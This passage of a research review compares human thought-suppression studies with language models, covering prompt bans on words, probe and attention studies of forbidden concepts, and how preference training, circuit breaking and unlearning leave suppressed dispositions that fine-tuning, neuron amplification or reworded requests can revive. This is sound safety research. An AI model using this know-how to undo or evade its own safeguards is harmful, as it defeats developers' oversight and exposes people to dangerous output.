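The think/no-think literature is larger than the white bear literature and looks less biased. In *Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval Suppression*, Clark, Todorovic and colleagues combined 500 effects from 120 studies. According to Niczyporuk, they found small to moderate forgetting in healthy people, and most of their tests detected no publication bias. A narrower meta-analysis by Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues also found forgetting in healthy people, but no significant effect in the combined group of people with psychological disorders or related symptoms. Wiechert and colleagues give that meta-analysis's average effect as 0.31 for the original cues.

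Some careful attempts to replicate the 2001 result have failed. In *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*, Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues report three experiments that were designed to replicate it and did not. Wiechert and colleagues ran a preregistered study of 150 people online, with an experimenter present by video. The forgetting effect was 0.03 with the original cues (interval −0.13 to 0.20) and 0.06 with the independent ones. For the original cues, the data were almost eight times as likely if suppression had no effect as under the alternative hypothesis they tested.

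The online setting might explain the lack of forgetting, since people at home may follow instructions less closely. Herholz mentions in a master's thesis that a later laboratory replication by Wiechert and colleagues found significant forgetting. But the online setting can't be the whole explanation, because the training study described below used video calls and also found forgetting.

Other experiments raise doubts about whether suppression causes the forgetting. In *Intentional forgetting needs intentional remembering* (2024), 39 people did the usual task and 40 did a version in which they never had to recall any words between learning and the final test. Only the first group showed forgetting, which suggests that the words people practised recalling had interfered with the suppressed ones. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest effect in the second. In *Memory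 Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up Later Recall*, Wolsink, Jacob and Merz (2026) found that suppression did not slow recall, although inhibiting a memory might be expected to do so.

A replication at many sites should help resolve the dispute. *Controlling unwanted memories* (2021) describes the plan, which covers both blocking a word and replacing it with another thought. Niczyporuk still described the project as ongoing in December 2025. Kevin van Schie gave a talk on it at an Association for Psychological Science (APS) convention in May 2026. The APS programme entry for that session, *Forgetting By Design* (2026), concludes that memory suppression "can be observed" but is sensitive to context. The entry summarises several lines of research together and gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how well the original finding held up across the sites.

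Niczyporuk considers the think/no-think findings stronger than the rebound findings, and the size of the literature supports her view. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because white bear experiments usually count how often a thought occurs when people are free or invited to think it, while think/no-think experiments test whether people can recall something from a cue.

### Training people to suppress their fears

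Therapists often advise against suppression, partly because people who score high on a questionnaire called the White Bear Suppression Inventory tend to have more anxiety and depression. But as Niczyporuk explains, many of its items measure whether people have unwanted thoughts, not whether they suppress them. When researchers score the two kinds of item separately, the suppression items mostly show no link with psychological problems. People troubled by more unwanted thoughts have more occasion to suppress them.

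Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, tested the effects of thought suppression directly by training 120 adults from 16 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. The participants listed events they feared, events they hoped for and neutral events that might happen to them, and gave each a cue word. Over three days of training, 61 of them suppressed some of their fears and 59 suppressed neutral events. Each time the cue for an event they were suppressing appeared, they had four seconds to recognise the event and stop themselves from imagining it. They did this 36 times for each event.

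Immediately after training, participants recalled fewer key details of suppressed events than of baseline events, which they had neither suppressed nor imagined. Suppressed events had also become less vivid and less upsetting than baseline events. Of the 61 people who suppressed fears, 15 felt more anxious about those fears than before training, but 15 also felt more anxious about their baseline fears. Without that comparison, suppression might have seemed to backfire for a quarter of them.

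Three months later, suppressed events no longer differed from baseline events in recall, vividness or emotion. The effect specific to suppression had faded without rebounding. Compared with before training, suppressed fears had become more vivid for 14 people, and baseline fears had become more vivid for 21. In the earlier notation, *a* was below *n* just after training and about equal to it three months later, which is persistence after a temporary weakening.

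However, although nobody had told them to continue, 82% of participants said they had used suppression on the trained fears during the three months, and 80% said they had used it on new ones. If they also suppressed the baseline fears, comparing trained and baseline fears could hide a lasting benefit or a rebound. Both kinds of fear were less vivid than before training, but some of that decline may have happened anyway as the feared events passed or became less likely.

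People who suppressed fears improved more in overall mental health than people who suppressed neutral events, but the difference was barely significant and had disappeared after three months. Participants who began with high anxiety seemed to benefit most, and their gains lasted. Only 11 people in the group that suppressed fears had probable post-traumatic stress disorder, so the study can't show that the training is safe for such patients in general. But the results count against the idea that deliberately suppressing a distressing thought usually makes it worse.

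Niczyporuk cites think/no-think studies in which people were worse at suppressing memories when they were under cognitive load, tired from a long session or short of sleep. The finding about load agrees with the white bear studies.

### Does forgetting weaken a disposition?

A memory is a simple kind of disposition. Someone who has learned the word pair is disposed to think of "maple" when she sees "waffle". If suppression makes her less likely to recall "maple" even when she tries, it has weakened that disposition, at least for a time. This is a counterexample to the claim that suppression always leaves a disposition at full strength.

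But the weakened disposition may be very narrow. Unless the independent-probe results hold up, a participant may still think of "maple" as readily as ever when she sees a tree. She may also relearn the suppressed pair quickly, as Ebbinghaus did with his lists. Researchers would have to compare her savings in relearning suppressed and baseline pairs to find out whether she has lost the memory or only finds it hard to retrieve.

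A prejudice is harder to forget than a word. A face, a name or an accent can prompt it, and it affects how people judge and treat others as well as what they remember. A man might forget a story about a violent skinhead and still expect the next skinhead he meets to be violent. The reduced anxiety in Mamat and Anderson's study is a closer parallel to prejudice, because a fear is a disposition to react. This reduction suggests that repeated suppression can weaken an emotional reaction for a while, but the participants were not trying to change how they judged other people.

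Forgetting one's own wrongdoing may weaken guilt without weakening the disposition to do it again. Niczyporuk describes experiments by Satish and colleagues in which people suppressed memories of their own immoral behaviour. The memories came back less often, and the bad feelings attached to them faded. But if guilt was helping to keep someone from hurting others, he may be more likely to do it again once he feels less guilty.

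## Telling a language model not to mention something

An instruction in a prompt does not change a language model's weights, so it can neither remove a disposition nor permanently strengthen one. It could still cause a rebound within a conversation, because the model's output depends on all the earlier text, including a ban the user has since lifted. To test this, researchers would have to lift the ban partway through a conversation and compare the results with those from a conversation that named the topic without forbidding it. The experiments described here all measured the model's output while the ban was in force, so they test for persistence and immediate enhancement but not for rebound.

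### The probability of a forbidden word

The most direct claim of ironic rebound in language models comes from *Don't Think of the White Bear*, which tested nine models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion parameters. The researchers built 5,000 prompts from templates. One prompt is a request for text about farm animals that doesn't use the word "sheep", followed by a sentence about cows and pigs. They varied the length of this extra text, the distractor, up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some distractors stayed on topic, some were grammatical filler with little meaning, and some restated what came before. They then measured how likely each model was to produce the forbidden word next.

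They define rebound as a positive value of

Δ(ℓ) = log₂ p(ℓ) − b

where p(ℓ) is the probability of the forbidden word after a distractor of length ℓ, and b is the average of log₂ p after the longest 5% of distractors. Each unit of Δ, called a bit, means a doubling of the probability.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Δ peaked at 13.2 bits with on-topic distractors and at 5.9 bits with repetition. At 13.2 bits, the forbidden word was about 9,000 times as likely as it was after the longest distractors. GPT-OSS-20B hardly rebounded by this measure, peaking at 1.6 bits with on-topic text. GPT-NeoX-20B is about the same size as GPT-OSS-20B and had some of the highest values, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

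This is not rebound in the psychologists' sense, because the ban is in force on both sides of the comparison, which differ only in how much text follows it. Naming sheep probably makes the word more likely for a while, with the effect fading as more text follows, so Δ could be positive even if the prompt had said "Do mention sheep". The researchers treat the word's probability after the longest distractors as its natural probability, because the ban's influence should have faded by then, but the effect of naming the word should have faded too.

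The timing also fits a fading reminder. Wherever the models showed a positive rebound, it had fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of distractors. Under ironic process theory, one would instead expect more distraction to make suppression fail more often. The researchers also defined a better test, a score that compares each prompt with a matched one containing no ban, but the values they tabulate for each model are for Δ instead.

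The researchers then looked for the cause in the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An attention head is a part of a layer that controls how much each earlier word contributes to the processing of the current one. They disabled the model's more than 1,000 heads one at a time. About 27% of the heads made the forbidden word more likely, 30% made it less likely, and the rest made little difference. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Heads in the early layers mostly suppressed the word, and the heads that amplified it most were in the middle layers.

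This may accurately describe how the model handles such prompts, but a head that amplifies "sheep" may simply repeat words from earlier in the text. To show that its effect is related to the prohibition, researchers would also have to disable the head in prompts that mention sheep without forbidding the word.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used a more useful baseline. He asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers, such as what the capital of France is. He asked each question with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. The difference in the word's probability between the two is the effect of the ban, including the effect of naming the word.

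In Rana's results, for questions where the model gave the word at least 80% of the time without the ban, the ban lowered the word's probability by about 56 percentage points on average, though the model still used it in 44% of its answers. The ban made almost no difference on average for words the model would have given less than 20% of the time.

The ban sometimes backfired, raising the probability of the forbidden word in about one question in six. Rana counted a question as a failure if the model's most likely answer contained the word, which happened with 624 questions. The ban had raised the word's probability in 27% of these failures and 13% of the successes. These increases are an immediate enhancement effect, although some may be noise, because running the same prompt twice in different batches changed the probability by a median of 0.003.

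Among the words that were unlikely without the ban, there were 62 failures, in which the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 41 points. Part of this increase follows from how the failures were chosen, since an unlikely word can only become the model's answer if its probability goes up. The comparison across all the questions avoids this problem. It shows that the ban usually works, is often too weak, and occasionally makes the word more likely.

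### Mentioned, suppressed and absent concepts

Ramnauth and Scassellati used probes to study what happens inside a model when it obeys an instruction not to mention something. They chose 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm, and wrote 136 requests such as "Describe an arctic environment." Each request had five versions: one added nothing, one asked the model to include the concept, one forbade the concept by name, one forbade it by description, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", and one forbade something unrelated, such as flowers.

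They trained probes for each concept at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes sorted roughly 80% of new examples correctly. The table gives average probe scores from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the concept is easier to read from the model's activity.

| Where the probe read the activity | Absent | Suppressed by name | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words tied to the concept, layer 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
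| Words tied to the concept, layer 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Words tied to the concept, layer 8 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Words tied to the concept, layer 16 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Words tied to the concept, layer 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Average over all words, layer 1 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Last word, layer 3 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

From layer 8 onwards, the words tied to the concept show the study's central result:

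mentioned > suppressed ≫ absent

In the layers for which Ramnauth and Scassellati list scores, when the prompt forbade the concept, it scored 0.02 to 0.07 lower than when the prompt requested it and 0.57 to 0.69 higher than when the prompt left it out. A forbidden concept therefore remains almost as readable as a requested one, which supports persistence, at least of the representation. The scores don't meet the harder test, which requires a forbidden concept to score higher than a requested one. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that they did not consistently find a true white bear effect.

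Three results in the early layers are exceptions. Two are differences of 0.01 and 0.03. The only large one, in the last row, may come from the wording of the prompts. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the name of the concept, whereas "Include white bear in the description" ends with "description". Early layers have moved little information from the middle of a sentence to its end, so the last word would carry more information about bears in the first prompt even if the ban had no effect.

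A more serious objection is that the probe can read the concept simply because the prompt contains its name. The first row of the table offers considerable support for this. Layer 0 holds the initial encoding of each word, before the network has related the words to one another, so the model can't yet have distinguished a ban from a request. The probe already scores 0.80 for both, so most of what it detects at these words doesn't depend on suppression.

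Ramnauth and Scassellati tried to answer the objection with the version that forbids a description. They also ran this version on two other models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT. The scores below are averages over all layers.

| Model | Absent | Suppressed by description | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

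The ordering is the same in all three models, so the probes are not just detecting the concept's name. But "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" is close to a dictionary definition of a polar bear. A model that understands the phrase will represent polar bears whether the prompt forbids them, asks for them or mentions them in passing. The control therefore shows that the models understand the description, but not that the ban keeps the concept active. Testing that would require a prompt that contains the same description but neither forbids nor requests it.

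The averages also include words in the prompt, so a score could be high because the concept is active while the model reads the instruction, even if it is much less active while the model writes.

### Attention to the forbidden words

Ramnauth and Scassellati found that the words tied to a concept received slightly less of the model's attention, on average, when the model was forbidden to mention the concept (about 1.0%) than when it was asked to mention it (about 1.2%). They had expected a ban to draw more attention to those words, as it might if the model had to keep checking for them.

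Some individual heads in the middle layers instead gave forbidden words more attention than requested ones. The largest difference, nearly 7 percentage points, was in a head in layer 14. With 129 pairs of prompts, this difference is very unlikely to be chance, though the position of the words in the two instructions may again explain some of it.

The better comparison is with prompts that forbid something unrelated, because it separates attention to the forbidden concept from a general response to being told not to do something. The average difference in this comparison was not significant, with only seven pairs. Ramnauth and Scassellati list five heads that showed a difference, with *p* values between about 0.004 and 0.016. In a model with about a thousand heads, chance alone would produce several values that low.

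Rana's results are another reason for caution about using attention to explain why a ban fails. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes. (Rana had not checked the successes in the first version of his paper.) In his experiment, the failures and successes began to differ only in the last six of the model's 28 layers.

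### Related ideas in the text

When Ramnauth and Scassellati told the model not to mention self-harm, it often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. To measure this leakage, they scored how similar each output was in meaning to the concept. The average score was 0.285 when they named the concept and told the model to avoid it, 0.273 when they didn't mention it, and about 0.395 when they asked for it. The difference between the first two was statistically significant but small.

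The small increase under the direct ban may not be specific to the forbidden concept. When the prompt forbade mentioning flowers, which are unrelated, the score was 0.297, meaning the text was slightly closer to white bears than when the prompt forbade mentioning white bears. If suppressing the concept had caused the increase, we would expect the direct ban to produce the higher score.

However, this comparison is uneven because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that broke the ban but kept outputs that named the concept when nothing forbade it. About 12% of the outputs under the unrelated ban named the concept, which would raise that group's score. The same problem affects the group with no added instruction, so the true leakage could be larger than 0.012. A fair test would remove every output that names the concept, whichever prompt produced it.

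The exclusions also make it less certain that the bans worked perfectly. The reported rate of explicit mentions under suppression is zero, but the number of outputs falls from 408 to 375 under the direct ban. If all 33 missing outputs had broken the ban, the failure rate would be about 8%, not far below the 10% of outputs that mentioned the concept when the prompt left it out.

Forbidding a description instead of a name produced about the same leakage. Rana suggests that users might avoid priming a word by not naming it, for example by forbidding all cities instead of "Paris", but he did not test this. The leakage results give his suggestion little support, though they concern related ideas and not the word itself.

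### Hiding an answer

Some developers train models on step-by-step reasoning. If they have only questions and answers, they can show another model both and ask it to write reasoning that leads from the question to the answer. This is called reverse chain-of-thought generation. However, the model may justify the answer it has seen instead of working towards it, which is a poor example for a student model that won't be given the answer. An obvious remedy is to add an instruction: "Reason step by step, but do not reveal the answer until the end."

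Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested whether this helps. Their main measure, trajectory anchoring, is the average over points in the reasoning of

H(next word | question, reasoning so far) − H(next word | question, answer, reasoning so far)

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word. Suppose the uncertainty at some point is 2 bits when the model isn't given the answer and 1.4 bits when it is. The difference, 0.6 bits, measures how much the answer is guiding the text at that point. Reasoning can score highly without containing any words from the answer.

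They also tried telling the model what to do instead of what to avoid. The model first wrote an abstract plan, with steps such as "calculate the ratio" but no values, and then followed it. The answer was visible throughout. In the scores below, 0 is the level for reasoning written without seeing the answer.

| Instruction | Reuse of the answer's words, 4B model | Trajectory anchoring, 4B model | Trajectory anchoring, 8B model |
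|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 47.5 | 49.6 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.8 |
| A stronger version, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 50.4 |
| Follow an abstract plan | 30.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |

In the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, the ban slightly reduced the reuse of the answer's words but made the reasoning depend more on the answer. The model sees the answer in every condition, so exposure to it can't explain the increase, whereas exposure to a concept's name can explain the increases in the probe studies. This is the clearest evidence here that a ban can increase the influence of what it forbids, but the effect is immediate enhancement, since the ban still applied.

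The evidence isn't strong, though. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the increase was only 1.2 points. Peng and colleagues also report in an appendix that an earlier measure seemed to show an "ironic increase", but the effect was no longer robust after they calibrated the measure against reasoning written without the answer. They had good reason to replace the earlier measure, which partly tracked the length of the reasoning. Still, a finding that appears under one measure and not another needs to be replicated.

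Peng and colleagues explain the increase with ironic process theory, arguing that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it. They did not look for such tracking inside the network. Another possible explanation is that telling the model to save the answer for the end encourages it to build up to the answer, which would make each step easier to predict from the answer.

The plan worked better in both models. It may have helped by supplying something else to focus on, as the red Volkswagen seems to have done for people in the white bear study. But writing in two stages involves more than dropping a prohibition, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the method mattered.

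The researchers also used a much larger model to generate reasoning in each of these ways, then trained other models on it. Qwen3-8B scored 38.2 on a test of long conversations after training on ordinary reasoning, 35.5 after training on reasoning written under the ban, and 39.4 after training on planned reasoning. On three other tests, training on reasoning written under the ban gave slightly better results than training on ordinary reasoning, and training on planned reasoning gave the best results.

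### Evidence from larger models

All the measurements of forbidden words, leakage and anchoring described so far come from models with about 20 billion parameters or fewer, and most come from models with 8 billion or fewer. Several of the nine models in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, including GPT-2 Small, were not trained to follow instructions. Their output after "do not mention" shows how they continue a text containing those words, which is a poor guide to how a modern assistant treats a request.

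Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied the internal activity of larger models. He asked several of Anthropic's Claude models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how strongly their activity resembled the pattern for that word. In every model he tested, the resemblance was weaker when he told the model not to think about the word, but still above the baseline.

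Lindsey measured the model's activity as it wrote a sentence unrelated to aquariums. This addresses one weakness of the probe scores, because the activity can't come from the model processing the word "aquariums" at that moment. The concept must have carried over from the instruction into the writing.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports the same ordering with a different method. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later. When they told Claude not to think about a concept, the concept's pattern was less active than when they told Claude to think about it, but much more active than when they never mentioned it. Patterns for "damn" and "failure" often appeared too. Anthropic suggests that Claude is recognising its own lapse, but people also write such words when they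 describe failing to control their thoughts, so the model may only have learned to associate the words with that kind of failure.

These patterns can affect what the model writes. In a separate test, Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and replacing its pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. A probe can't show whether the pattern for a forbidden concept also influences the text, but a similar replacement could.

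Both studies with Claude fit the ordering of mentioned, suppressed and absent concepts, so persistence of the representation doesn't seem to be limited to small models. Like the probe study, they compare forbidding a concept with requesting it and with not mentioning it, which doesn't separate the effect of forbidding the concept from the effect of naming it. An instruction about what to think also differs from an instruction about what to say. Lindsey notes that more recent Claude models show some signs of keeping what they think further apart from what they say.

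It is unclear whether bans raise the probability of forbidden words in models of this size as often as they did in Rana's models, or whether the increase in anchoring, already smaller in the 8-billion-parameter model, would disappear. The effect of bans in long conversations is also unclear. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a stronger white bear effect might emerge when a model has to keep suppressing something through a long or demanding task, but their prompts asked only for short descriptions.

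## What safety training leaves inside a network

Unlike an instruction in a prompt, safety training changes the network's weights, so it could in principle remove a disposition. Researchers can check whether it did by comparing the trained network with a copy saved before training.

### Steering around the toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, made this comparison in GPT-2 Medium, an old, small model. They trained it to produce obscenities, insults and other toxic text less often, then looked for what had changed inside the model.

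They used direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of continuations of the same text, here one clean and one toxic. For each pair, the training procedure tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

P is the probability that the model now gives the clean continuation, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. N is the same ratio for the toxic continuation, β is a constant, and σ is the function used in the probe formula. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. With β set to 1, doubling the probability of the clean continuation and halving that of the toxic continuation reduces the loss to about 0.22. The loss depends on the disposition only through the probabilities of text, so masking the disposition can reduce it as much as removing the disposition would.

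Each of the model's 24 layers includes a block of 4,096 units, which researchers call neurons. The block adds the following to the activity passing through the network:

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the incoming activity. Each neuron has a key kᵢ that determines when it responds and a value vᵢ that determines what it adds. The function f leaves a large positive match between x and the key almost unchanged and reduces a large negative match to nearly zero. Lee and colleagues used a probe for toxic text to find neurons whose values make swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting one such value from the activity in the last layer cut the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.305.

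Preference training cut the score further, to 0.208, by changing the activity that reached the toxic neurons. Their keys and values hardly changed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a toxic neuron's key is (1, 0) and the incoming activity is (2, 1). The match is 2, so the neuron adds about twice its value. If earlier layers shift the activity to (−2, 1), the match is −2 and the neuron adds almost nothing, even though its weights are the same.

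In GPT-2, the shift came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small and scattered because preference training discourages large departures from the original model. They contrast this with a 2023 study in which Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models on artificial tasks, typically without such a restraint. That study found changes concentrated in the late layers, like a wrapper around abilities the models still had.

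Lee and colleagues then reversed the effect by amplifying the keys of just seven toxic neurons, which made those neurons respond more strongly. The toxicity score rose to 0.458. In the earlier notation, *n* was 0.453, *d* was 0.208 and *a* was 0.458, the pattern of a masked disposition. The close match between *n* and *a* means little, though, because the researchers chose how far to amplify the keys. They also compared the result with the unmodified original model rather than with the original model after the same amplification. If the amplified original would have scored 0.6, for example, some of the benefit of the training had survived.

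### Small changes almost everywhere

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether reduced activity in toxic neurons explains why preference training lowers toxicity. They applied this training to GPT-2 Medium and three newer models, then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their post-training activity levels. If the training had worked mainly through these neurons, toxicity should have fallen almost as far as it did with the full training.

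| Model | Toxicity before training | After preference training | Original model, 256 toxic neurons changed | Original model, four groups of neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

(Yang and colleagues scored toxicity with a different program, so their figures for GPT-2 differ from the earlier ones.)

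The toxic neurons account for about 24% of the reduction in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, and only 2 to 3% in the other two models. The rest comes from small shifts across the whole network. A little over half of all neurons came to push the activity away from the direction associated with toxicity. The others came to push it slightly towards that direction, but their combined effect was smaller.

The last column divides neurons into four groups by whether their values point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activity was positive or negative before training. Together, the groups contain every neuron whose contribution became less toxic, so it isn't surprising that changing them all reproduces the effect of training. The small contribution of the obviously toxic neurons is more informative.

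Amplifying a few toxic neurons can bring toxic text back even if training worked mostly through other neurons. The experiment that amplified seven of them therefore shows that those seven can still produce toxic text, but not that training worked by making them less active.

Yang and colleagues suggest that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disturbance almost anywhere might reactivate them. Their experiments don't test this, because they start with the original models and make them less toxic. To test it, researchers have to disturb models that have already had safety training, which they usually do by training them on something else.

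### The compression argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a general reason why further training should undo safety training so easily. It claims that language models are elastic, meaning that after a disturbance they tend to return towards the behaviour they learned in pre-training.

They treat a language model as a device for compressing text. If a model gives the next word a probability of *p*, a suitable code can store that word in about −log₂ *p* bits. A word with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. A model that predicts a text better can therefore store it in fewer bits, so training a model to predict is equivalent to training it to compress.

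A network of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. Suppose that it has to compress an enormous set of pre-training text, D₁, a much smaller set of safety examples, D₂, and a small amount of new training data, D₃. As D₃ grows, the network compresses both of the older sets less well. Ji and colleagues' main theorem compares the damage:

rate of damage to D₂ ≈ k × rate of damage to D₁, where k = size of D₁ / size of D₂

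The sign ≈ here means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pre-training text is 1,000 times as large as the safety data, the network loses what it learned from the safety data on the order of 1,000 times as fast as what it learned from the pre-training text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem assumes that the network compresses all three sets jointly and weights each by its size, so the order of training makes no difference. In practice, developers do safety training after pre-training, and recent training usually influences a network's output more than its share of the data would suggest. If the weighting were literally correct, safety training would have almost no effect on any opening that also occurs in the pre-training text. Yet about 6,000 pairs of continuations were enough to halve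 GPT-2's toxicity score. The theorem also depends on an assumption about how common different texts are, which Ji and colleagues say needs checking. The theorem offers a possible explanation of why safety training is fragile, but the evidence for elasticity comes mainly from their experiments.

### Resistance and rebound in trained models

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pre-trained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. Rebound, in their sense, is the tendency of a more thoroughly aligned model to return faster to its pre-trained behaviour when someone trains it in the opposite direction.

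*Language Models Resist Alignment* tests for resistance by fine-tuning a model in three equal stages and saving a copy after each. It then trains earlier copies on text generated by later ones (forward alignment), and later copies on text generated by earlier ones (inverse alignment). If models resist alignment, inverse alignment should be easier and should leave a lower training loss. Inverse alignment gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three base models, three kinds of fine-tuning data and three pairs of stages, though the gaps ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.096.

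The consistency is impressive, but the two directions use different text. A training loss depends partly on how predictable the text is, and earlier copies may have written more predictable text than later ones. Training an unrelated model on both sets would show whether this explains the result. All three copies had also already been fine-tuned somewhat, so none of the comparisons tests a return to the pre-trained model.

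To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 bad ones. The good and bad examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe replies to users in the other. Models trained on more good examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once training on bad examples began, and ended up lower than those of models trained on fewer good examples. After the initial drop, the scores levelled off.

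If a model with more suppression starts higher but ends up lower than one with less after the same amount of bad training, that looks something like the human rebound effect. The faster drop alone wouldn't show much, because a model that starts higher has further to fall.

But the human definition of rebound compares people who have suppressed a thought with people who never did, while this experiment compares more suppression with less, since even the least aligned models had seen 1,000 good examples. Suppose, using invented figures, that after the same bad training a model with 10,000 good examples has a safety score of 30 and a model with 1,000 has a score of 40. A model with no good examples might score 50, which would mean that alignment did harm. It might also score 20, which would mean that even the most aligned model is still safer than it would have been without alignment.

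The suppression also ends differently in the two studies. In the skinhead study, the experimenters just stopped asking participants to avoid stereotypes. Ji and colleagues trained their models to do the opposite of what they had learned, which is more like paying participants to write stereotyped essays and then counting the stereotypes. Learning to tell safe replies from unsafe ones may also make it easier for a model to learn the unsafe kind, whatever happened to its original tendencies. Their result is good evidence that alignment is easy to reverse, but only weak evidence that alignment strengthens the unwanted tendency.

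Ji and colleagues compared versions of Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and found that the initial drop was steeper in larger models. It was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. Both results fit the compression argument, but they cover a narrow range, and the largest of these models is small by current standards.

### Harmless training that weakens safeguards

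Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples are harmless and nobody means to undo the safety training. According to Lee and colleagues, in early studies of this kind, about 100 examples were sometimes enough to undo a model's safety training.

If the new training examples never call for a refusal, nothing in them rewards the model for keeping the ability to refuse. Later training can also easily overwrite safety training if it consists of small changes scattered across the network. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, which suggests that changing how a model begins its answers might be enough to disable a refusal.

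More recently, in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to study knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained one model on the full collection of text, then used circuit breaking to suppress its dangerous knowledge. This method trains a network to scramble its own activity when it processes harmful material. They trained other models on text with documents on the dangerous topics filtered out.

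Circuit breaking worked well until the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary text unrelated to biology. It then quickly lost its effect, and the model again answered questions about the dangerous topics. The same fine-tuning made no difference to the filtered models. Nothing in the new text taught the first model any biology, so the knowledge must have survived the circuit breaking. This is persistence in a fairly clear form, though it concerns what a model knows and not whether it refuses. (Reworded or disguised requests can also get past the safety training of many models, with no change to the weights at all.)

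Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always damage a model's safeguards. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of correct answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and the model did not start giving malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. This doesn't contradict Qi and colleagues, because the test wasn't mainly about refusals. Together, the two studies suggest that fine-tuning can weaken some safeguards while leaving others intact.

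### Relearning as a test of removal

An ability that does not return after unrelated training may still have left traces in the network that make it easier to relearn. Researchers can detect these traces with savings, a measure Ebbinghaus devised for memory, by comparing how much training the network needs to relearn the ability with how much a network that never had it needs to learn it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran this test on two small models. They trained one on English and Korean text and the other, which they call the oracle, only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's predictions in both languages, until the two were practically indistinguishable. Judged by behaviour alone, the bilingual model had forgotten its Korean.

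When both models were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle, which had never seen the language. This showed that some trace of Korean had survived in the formerly bilingual model, even though the two models had behaved almost identically before the retraining.

The bilingual model had trained on twice as much text, so it may have been better at learning in general. Lee, Foote and colleagues repeated the experiment with arithmetic, training both models for the same number of steps. One model learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, while the oracle learned only addition and subtraction, with extra English text to make up the difference. The model previously trained on multiplication still relearned it faster than the oracle learned it, so the amount of training does not explain this result.

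A third network started from random weights and learned to copy the oracle's predictions. It relearned about as slowly as the oracle. It had the same target as the formerly bilingual model and ended up behaving the same way, so the difference in savings must come from what was already in the weights when the copying began.

These results suggest a practical use for distillation, which trains one network to copy another's predictions. A developer first suppresses the unwanted ability in the usual way, then distils the suppressed model into a fresh network. The copy learns from the first model's behaviour, which never shows the suppressed ability, so it has little opportunity to acquire that ability.

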